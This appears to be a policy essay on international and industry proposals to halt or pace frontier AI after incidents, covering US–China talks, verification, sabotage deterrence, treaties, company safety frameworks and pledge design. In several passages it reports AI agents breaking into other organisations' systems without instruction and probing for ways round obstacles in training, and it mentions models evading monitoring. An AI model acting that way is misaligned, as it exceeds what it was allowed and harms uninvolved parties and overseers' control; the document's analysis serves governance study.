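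Nobody knows exactly how far the United States leads China, partly because developers in both countries keep their strongest systems private. The lead also depends on what is measured. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American products by some months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If analysts estimated the lead at between four and fourteen months, a government determined to stay ahead would slow down by no more than four months.

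A month of lead is also worth more when progress is faster. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer nine months ahead has systems that can complete tasks nearly six times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same developer's systems could complete tasks 32 times as long. A government may therefore become less willing to give up its lead just as the case for slowing down gets stronger.

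Amodei's limit applies only when one side slows down alone. If both sides slowed equally, the nine-month lead would last as long as the agreement did. This is the purpose of his third step, in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His other requests may make that step harder. In the essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked for action against smuggling and against China's remote use of data centres abroad. These measures would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown. But Chinese officials may see a slowdown proposal paired with a plan to keep China behind as an attempt to make the current ranking permanent. This is the security dilemma again, since a measure that makes one side feel safe enough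 to slow down gives the other a reason to speed up.

### Sacks's conclusion and the danger to both sides

On the day of the call, David Sacks was among those who drew a stronger conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing that a slowdown simply lets adversaries without such safety concerns catch up. Amodei sees a lead as time that can be used for safety, but by Sacks's argument every month used that way is a loss. Bessent took a similar position in November, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

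This reasoning works well if the main danger is what a rival would do with AI it controls, but a lead gives no protection against a system that nobody controls. Such a system would not serve American interests just because an American company built it, and it could spread to computers in any country. In June and July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an Australian public health scheme and of another company whose work OpenAI had no wish to harm, neither of which was an adversary of the United States.

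China's leaders have the same reason as America's to fear losing control of their own AI systems, and they also have reason to fear that the United States will lose control of its systems. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a government focused on survival should prefer mutual restraint therefore applies to both governments. The argument will not persuade officials who think loss of control is very unlikely, and it doesn't guarantee that China would keep an agreement. But it does mean that "China will catch up" is not a sufficient objection to a halt that China joins.

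Sacks also claims that adversaries do not share these concerns. Berkowitz similarly wrote that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment". American commentators are not the best authorities on that point, and Chinese sources give a more mixed picture.

### What China has said and done

*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports China's response to Amodei, which came two days after his essay appeared. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive AI development. Several American chief executives had already called for a slowdown, so his remarks amount to a refusal to endorse one.

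The refusal may have been as much a reaction to who made the proposal as to the proposal itself. The same essay warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry's remarks as a response to Amodei's request that the United States hold back China's AI capabilities. A government could reject that request and still be willing to discuss limits that applied equally to everyone.

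President Xi Jinping has spoken more favorably about AI safety. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). He had made a similar point about human control in Washington in September. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasted his tone with that of Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

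The concern predates the summer's incidents. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework whose list of future risks included AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. This resembles Carlsmith's idea of misaligned power-seeking. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, and several Chinese colleagues joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers in Shanghai to call for red lines that countries could verify.

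In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These statements show that some Chinese officials, researchers and companies took the danger seriously before July 2026. They are weak evidence about how the same people reacted to the Hugging Face attack, which neither Guo nor Xi mentioned in the remarks Xinhua reported. No Chinese chief executive joined the four AI company leaders who endorsed pacing in September.

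Many Chinese commentators distrusted American motives. In July, before Xi's visit to Washington, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that month. Some Chinese suspect that Washington wants a slowdown to stay ahead, much as some Americans suspect that Beijing would use one to catch up.

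Others were more hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, argued that the meeting had helped the two countries take a more pragmatic approach to AI.

China has accepted that loss of control is a shared risk and agreed to talk about it, but neither China nor the United States has offered to slow its own developers.

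### The incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for a September meeting. The incidents therefore cannot explain why the two governments began talking, although they may have influenced what the governments discussed.

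Economic officials met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments committed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

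Both governments published the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" and lists the same two commitments as the seventh of eight outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two versions, which otherwise differ mainly in whether the next exchange would take place "by" or "in" November. Governments often describe the same meeting quite differently, so such close agreement is good evidence that the commitment is real.

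Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum safety measures. Xiong's account for Xinhua mentions neither agreement, only Xi's call for coordination and human control.

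The channel's purpose is clearer than its rules. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Nearly two months later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

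A government also can't warn a rival about an incident it hasn't heard of. Australia, for example, didn't learn of the June Medicare breach until September. Unless companies have to report incidents quickly to their own government, an alert to Beijing could arrive long after the company noticed the problem. Even when officials know, they may hesitate, because an alert reveals a weakness to a rival and perhaps how advanced the system was.

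Even if a halt fails, the channel could still prevent retaliation, which would be worse. In RAND's simulated crisis, whether players wanted to fight China or work with it depended on whom they blamed. If Beijing promptly told Washington that one of its systems had escaped, Washington might not retaliate, though whether Washington believed this would depend on the evidence Beijing provided.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

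Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and say they will share alerts about serious incidents.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose such a framework himself. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

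| | Who has agreed | Who is missing | What nobody can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, 25 September | The United States and China | Other states with frontier developers, and the developers themselves | Any duty to send an alert or to act on one |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Testing and alerts, for which the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits |
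| Guterres's call, 23 November | No state has yet committed itself | Every state whose consent a framework would need | The one-year timetable |

The Paris Call's most important gap is that the two countries that could restrain nearly all frontier developers did not sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but their signatures do not bind Google or Meta, let alone a Chinese competitor.

Guterres's proposal faces open opposition. Four days before Guterres made it, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the end of 2026, the chief obstacle to a global agreement may therefore be the United States' unwillingness as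 much as China's.

### How inspectors might verify a halt

Each government would want to check that the other had stopped. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips, so it is easier to detect than most research. Only a few factories can produce the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, record where each one went and visit data centres to confirm it was there. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can help find them.

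Inspectors then have to learn what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a well-known language model:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records that show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that every snapshot matches a training run the developer has declared. They can repeat parts of the run to test the records.
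4. Authorities track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large hidden supply.

Random sampling can be quite effective. If 5% of the chips in a data centre had done undeclared work, checking 100 of them would give inspectors a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% had done so, the chance would fall to 63%, and inspectors would need a larger sample to be as confident.

But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. American officials have restricted China to Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply. The more chips China makes at home, the less a register kept by foreign manufacturers would reveal. Smugglers can also move chips, and companies can rent them in other countries. A treaty would have to cover the overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.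 The Commerce Department tightened its rules on these centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Inspectors may also struggle to tell training from ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. If a halt let companies keep running their existing models, a company could cheat by passing off training as ordinary use. Switching whole data centres off would be far easier to verify, since inspectors could read the electricity meter, but the public would lose services it uses every day.

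Better training methods can make a limit on computing power obsolete. If researchers each year found ways to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow a model that had originally needed nine times as much. Inspectors would have to lower the limit or restrict the research itself, which is much harder to see than a data centre.

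Inspection also exposes secrets. Inspectors who examine training records may learn how to copy the model, and a map of data centres would help anyone planning to attack them. Technical methods can hide some of this information, for instance by giving inspectors a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. These methods are not yet proven in use between hostile states, and building them would take much longer than the few weeks in which governments might want to respond to an incident.

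### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals try to avoid the need for trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will deter each other from racing for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying on a rival's project and secretly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. They argue that it would have reason to do so whether it expected the rival to succeed or to lose control, since either outcome would threaten its survival. They think deterrence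 of this kind already roughly describes the relationship between the major powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and use inspections to reassure each other.

The scheme would reduce the reward for continuing alone, because a nine-month lead is worth little if a rival will wreck the project before it succeeds. Neither side has to agree to anything, so the arrangement could work between governments that refuse to negotiate.

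The scheme requires each side to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, because everybody knows when a bomb has exploded. AI capabilities improve gradually, often inside a company, so a government might strike too early or discover the project too late. A project with good security and spare copies of its model might also survive an attack. The July incident did little damage, so it probably would not have crossed any line. The scheme therefore offers no obvious way to turn an early warning into a halt.

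Incidents could also make the scheme more dangerous. If AI agents of unknown origin attacked a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake an American accident for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. That mistake becomes more plausible as states plan more openly to sabotage each other's AI.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless its makers first learn to control it, wants states to agree to stop developing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, contains MIRI's draft agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training until its members can develop superintelligence safely.

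The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold for California's SB 53. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. People could still use existing AI systems, but the draft would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify.

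| | Deterrence by sabotage | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent required | None | The United States and China, then other states |
| What each side must detect | A rival's bid for dominance | Hidden chips, forbidden training and forbidden research |
| What may continue | Development that rivals are willing to tolerate | Existing systems and small training runs |
| Most serious failure | An attack that is mistaken or leads to war | A secret project, or no agreement at all |

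The treaty is better suited to a halt after an incident because it specifies what each side must stop and gives inspectors something definite to check. It also requires far more of governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that technical progress could weaken the limits. Banning research would be particularly difficult in open societies, where scientists publish and discuss their ideas freely.

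The schemes differ less when a state refuses to cooperate. The MIRI draft also allows members to act against a country that threatens to build superintelligence, so some risk of conflict remains. But a treaty would give that country clear notice of the rule and a chance to let inspectors in before anyone attacked. Deterrence might work as a fallback if negotiations failed, though governments could respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding the facilities that inspectors would need to see.

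### After the Cuban missile crisis

Bitter rivals have previously agreed on limits after a frightening event. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Diplomatic messages took hours to arrive, so on the last day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had Moscow radio broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles.

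The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened at the end of August. On 5 August, they and Britain also signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis is good evidence that states do not need to trust or like each other to reach an agreement. Washington and Moscow were on much worse terms than Washington and Beijing were in 2026. By late November of that year, Trump and Xi had met three times and were preparing for a fourth meeting, though Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

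The test ban was easier to verify than an AI halt would be. American and Soviet negotiators had argued for years about inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

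That compromise also made the treaty easy to accept. Both countries kept developing nuclear weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. A comparable AI agreement might ban some especially dangerous and visible activity while letting the race continue in other areas.

The Cuban missile crisis was one of several causes of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth had alarmed the public. The crisis added urgency to talks that had already produced drafts and identified the main disagreements.

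Kennedy and Khrushchev had also felt the danger themselves. Kennedy spent thirteen days, and Khrushchev about a week, wondering whether his next decision would start a nuclear war. The July attack hurt nobody, and if Trump and Xi followed it at all, they saw it as a problem at an American company. Governments might respond very differently to an incident that killed people in both countries.

The two governments of 2026 set up their incident channel faster than Washington and Moscow did. They announced it about two months after the attack but had not yet explained how it would work. The test ban came a little over nine months after the missile crisis. The same interval after the July attack would end in April 2027, so the lack of a limit by early December does not yet show that the two countries have missed their chance. But nuclear weapons did not improve much during those nine months, whereas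 METR's trend implies that the length of tasks AI systems can complete could grow nearly sixfold in the same time.

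## Halts agreed before an incident happens

Most calls for a joint slowdown in 2026 came after the July attack, when everyone knew whose agents had carried it out and who would gain if OpenAI stopped. Developers could instead agree before an incident on what counts as serious, who must stop, and what would allow them to start again.

Suppose five similar developers consider a rule that any of them that has an incident must stop for three months. If they wait until after an incident to negotiate, the developer responsible will argue that it was minor, and its four rivals will argue that it was serious because they would gain ground from the halt. Before any incident, each has the same one-in-five chance of being the next to stop, so the rule favours nobody. Even a developer that doesn't believe in the danger may sign, because it expects never to have to stop.

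An agreement to halt, made before any incident, weakens two parts of the case that deployment will continue. It settles in advance what an incident means, and it lets each party promise to stop only if the others do. Other parts of the case remain, because several developers could still build the systems, someone would still have to enforce the promise, and a developer that never signed would still put pressure on the rest.

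The disputes over evidence also arise when people draft the trigger for a halt. A trigger works best if observers can apply it without agreeing on why the system acted. OpenAI and METR disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but both would have agreed that an agent broke into another company's computers. However, drafters of such a precise trigger must foresee the kind of incident that happens, and few people in 2025 would have thought to write a rule about hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board.

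A trigger that requires a company to halt whenever it finds an intrusion also gives the company a reason to search its logs less carefully. Signatories could reduce this problem by letting outsiders search the logs, or by punishing a late report more heavily than the incident itself.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes the scheme whose antitrust risks Felstead examined. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own, and they all resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

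Unlike an ordinary safety policy, the scheme requires the other developers to pause too. A failed test therefore delays every participant, and the company that reported it keeps its place. If the others did not pause, the company that tests most honestly would fall behind. The scheme's success depends heavily on what counts as "related" work. If the definition is too narrow, rivals will carry on with nearly identical models, but if it is so broad that one failed test stops an industry, developers will be slow to join.

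Alaga and Schuett describe a fourth version besides the voluntary, shared-auditor and formal-agreement versions that Felstead compared. In this version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find a dangerous capability. Only this version applies to developers that never wanted to take part, and only within the legislature's territory.

All four schemes would trigger a pause based on what a model can do. OpenAI was testing hacking ability in July, so a high enough score could have led to a pause. The attack instead showed what the agents would do without being asked. A scheme meant to respond to power-seeking would also need a trigger based on conduct, which can come to light long after testing ends.

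Developers have since adopted parts of the scheme. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories should go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

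Both arrangements concern a company's own models, so neither obliges a company to stop because a competitor's model has failed. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it names no event that would start such a period. When OpenAI paused in September, no rival had promised to join it.

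### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave the company-by-company approach its usual name, "if-then commitments". A developer names a capability and the precaution it would require, and promises to delay deployment, and development if necessary, if a model reaches that capability before the precaution is ready. In Karnofsky's main example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get it to do so.

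The if-then form appeals to people who disagree about AI. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who expects them in thirty years can accept the same commitment, because they disagree only about when its condition will be met. The form also lets a developer avoid paying for precautions against dangers its models do not yet pose.

Karnofsky was describing an existing practice. METR had proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

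### What three companies promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees them.

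| | When safeguards fall short | If rivals do less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No deployment at High, and no unprotected development at Critical | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Delay development if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | The promise to delay does not apply once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
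| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No external release of a model with a critical capability until a governance body accepts the safety case | Adopting the precautions "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for loosening a requirement in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

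The clause was new in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. That framework tracked model autonomy as one of several dangers. The 2025 revision kept a threshold for AI that improves itself, but moved autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards to a list of research topics without thresholds. Both are close to the behaviour Carlsmith worries about, so the revision left OpenAI with firm triggers for a model's skill at hacking, but no trigger for a model that starts hacking on its own.

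Newer documents fill some of the gap. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices meet Californian and European law, and kept its older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework's processes apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model also needed one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

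In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its scaling of models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's AI development threatening catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its rules widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then disclose the change and press the US government to regulate.

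The third version, in February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with the narrower one in the table. A rival's conduct, which less than three years earlier had been grounds only for an emergency exception, became a main condition of the promise. In Billy Perrigo's TIME article *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks its models pose.

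### Whether a rival's conduct should loosen a promise

The best argument for these clauses is the familiar one that a careful company may add very little safety by halting alone. It is also better for a company that would abandon its promise under enough pressure to admit this in advance, and to commit to announcing it publicly, than to drop the promise quietly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements could warn governments.

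How much risk a second dangerous developer adds depends on whether its system shares a fault with the first developer's. If it does, the second developer might add no risk. If the risks are independent, adding a 10% risk to a rival's 20% raises the total to 28%, which is hard to call negligible. Anthropic's 2024 reasoning therefore fits dangers from shared faults much better than independent ones.

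The case against the clauses is that they release a developer from its promise when that promise is hardest to keep. A developer with no close competitor rarely needs a written commitment to be careful. If every company has such a clause, one defector can release them all. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival has gone too far, often from rumours, because competitors keep their strongest systems private. A company that wants to continue will therefore find it easy to believe that one has.

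A clause saying that a company may loosen its rules if a rival goes ahead does less damage if the company also offers to stop if the rival stops. Anthropic made such an offer in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The clause alone shows rivals only that restraint is fragile, but the offer gives them a way to bring about a halt.

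OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence so far that thresholds written in advance can affect what developers do. OpenAI slowed work on Astra partly because the model might have reached the Critical level, which the company had defined long before anyone knew which model would approach it. It did not wait for proof or look to its competitors. But OpenAI's other stated reason was the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell how much effect the threshold had by itself.

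The same episode shows how easily a company can change its own rules. On the day OpenAI announced the pause, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted developers to produce before continuing frontier training. There are good reasons to revise rules written without the summer's incidents in mind, but a competitor deciding whether to rely on such rules has to consider that the company can change them just as they begin to constrain it.

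### Perplexity as a shared limit

Each company also defines its thresholds in its own terms, which makes promises hard to compare. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity as a common measure to compare their models. He had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

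Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the "pretraining loss" that developers track in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large collection of text. Each developer would adopt the same limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

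A limit on computing power becomes obsolete as training methods improve. Measuring perplexity avoids this problem because better methods lower it, just as more chips do. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, though they help competitors judge the company's progress.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a policy proposal on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes its two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and thought every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.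 Shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, a risk they said OpenAI had taken by pausing in September.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. They suggested only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is fair to the text as it stands but too harsh on the principle.

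Where developers set the limits matters a great deal because progress on this measure has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Developers with limits spaced 0.05 apart would have reached a new one every 27 months at the old rate. At the new rate they would reach one about every four months, which leaves little time to invent and test the safeguards for the next.

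### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives examples from Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

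The second drawback is that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. The third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI's experience also supports Kaplan's view, since its agents increasingly probed for ways round obstacles during reinforcement learning.

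OpenAI's published scores also support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing more capable later models. He added that scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies split text into different units and train on different data. OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own code, which no competitor can use. Mowshowitz still wanted every developer to publish its figures, since even a trend within one company gives some indication of its pace.

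Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant of these to power-seeking. A wider set of measures is harder to game, but each added measure gives a developer close to a limit something new to dispute.

Another approach is to cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would count borderline work as capabilities work, so that a company gains little by relabelling it. They would exempt safety research and service to outside users, so a halted project's staff and chips could still be put to good use.

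A capability limit can take effect without an incident, but developers could also tie one to incidents. They might agree, for instance, that after a serious incident nobody crosses the next capability threshold until the cause is known. With either kind of limit, each developer would want to know that enough others were bound by it.

### A pledge that needs four signatures

Suppose five developers are considering a written pledge. After an incident of a specified kind, every signatory must stop training and running the class of systems involved until an auditor they have all accepted approves a repair. The pledge binds nobody until four of the five have signed.

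Suppose each developer values the outcomes as follows, with the danger already counted. If all five continue after an incident, each gets 2. If all five halt, each gets 6. If four halt and one continues, the four get 4 each and the other gets 8. A developer that halts alone gets −1, and that prospect is what keeps all five running today. Here is A's choice about whether to sign:

| How many of the others sign | A signs | A does not sign |
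|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 6 | 8 |

The table no longer contains a −1 because, if too few others sign, A's signature has no effect and A carries on as before. If three others sign, A's signature brings the halt into force and doubles what A gets. A can therefore sign first without having to trust anyone.

American states have used the same device. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once the members hold a majority of all electors. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and has not yet had to change how it awards its electors.

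The weakness is in the last row, where four developers have signed and the fifth gets 8 by staying out but only 6 by joining. Each developer would prefer to stay out while the others sign, so all of them may wait. Requiring all five signatures would remove this incentive, because no halt could begin without A, and A would get 6 by joining and 2 by staying out. But it would give a veto to any developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. If each is 90% likely to be willing to sign, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least four signatures is 92%, but the chance of getting all five is only 59%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, must be ratified by 44 named states before it can take effect, and it is still not in force.

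A company policy that loosens whenever any rival goes ahead has the weakness of the five-signature rule, since one developer can end everyone's restraint.

A halt signed by four of five developers may still fail if the fifth keeps running its system. If each running system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the pledge cuts the total risk from 41% to 10%. But if the incident exposed a fault that all five systems share, and one running system is enough to cause the disaster, the pledge doesn't reduce the risk.

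E may also be the leading developer. The other four would then lose customers and influence to it by halting, and might value the halt at 1 instead of 4. That is less than the 2 they get if all five continue, so no company would agree to be the fourth to sign. A better rule would name the developers who must sign, or require that the signatories together control most of the computing power. Four companies that had already bound themselves would also have a strong reason to ask their government to bind the fifth, though it could not bind a foreign competitor.

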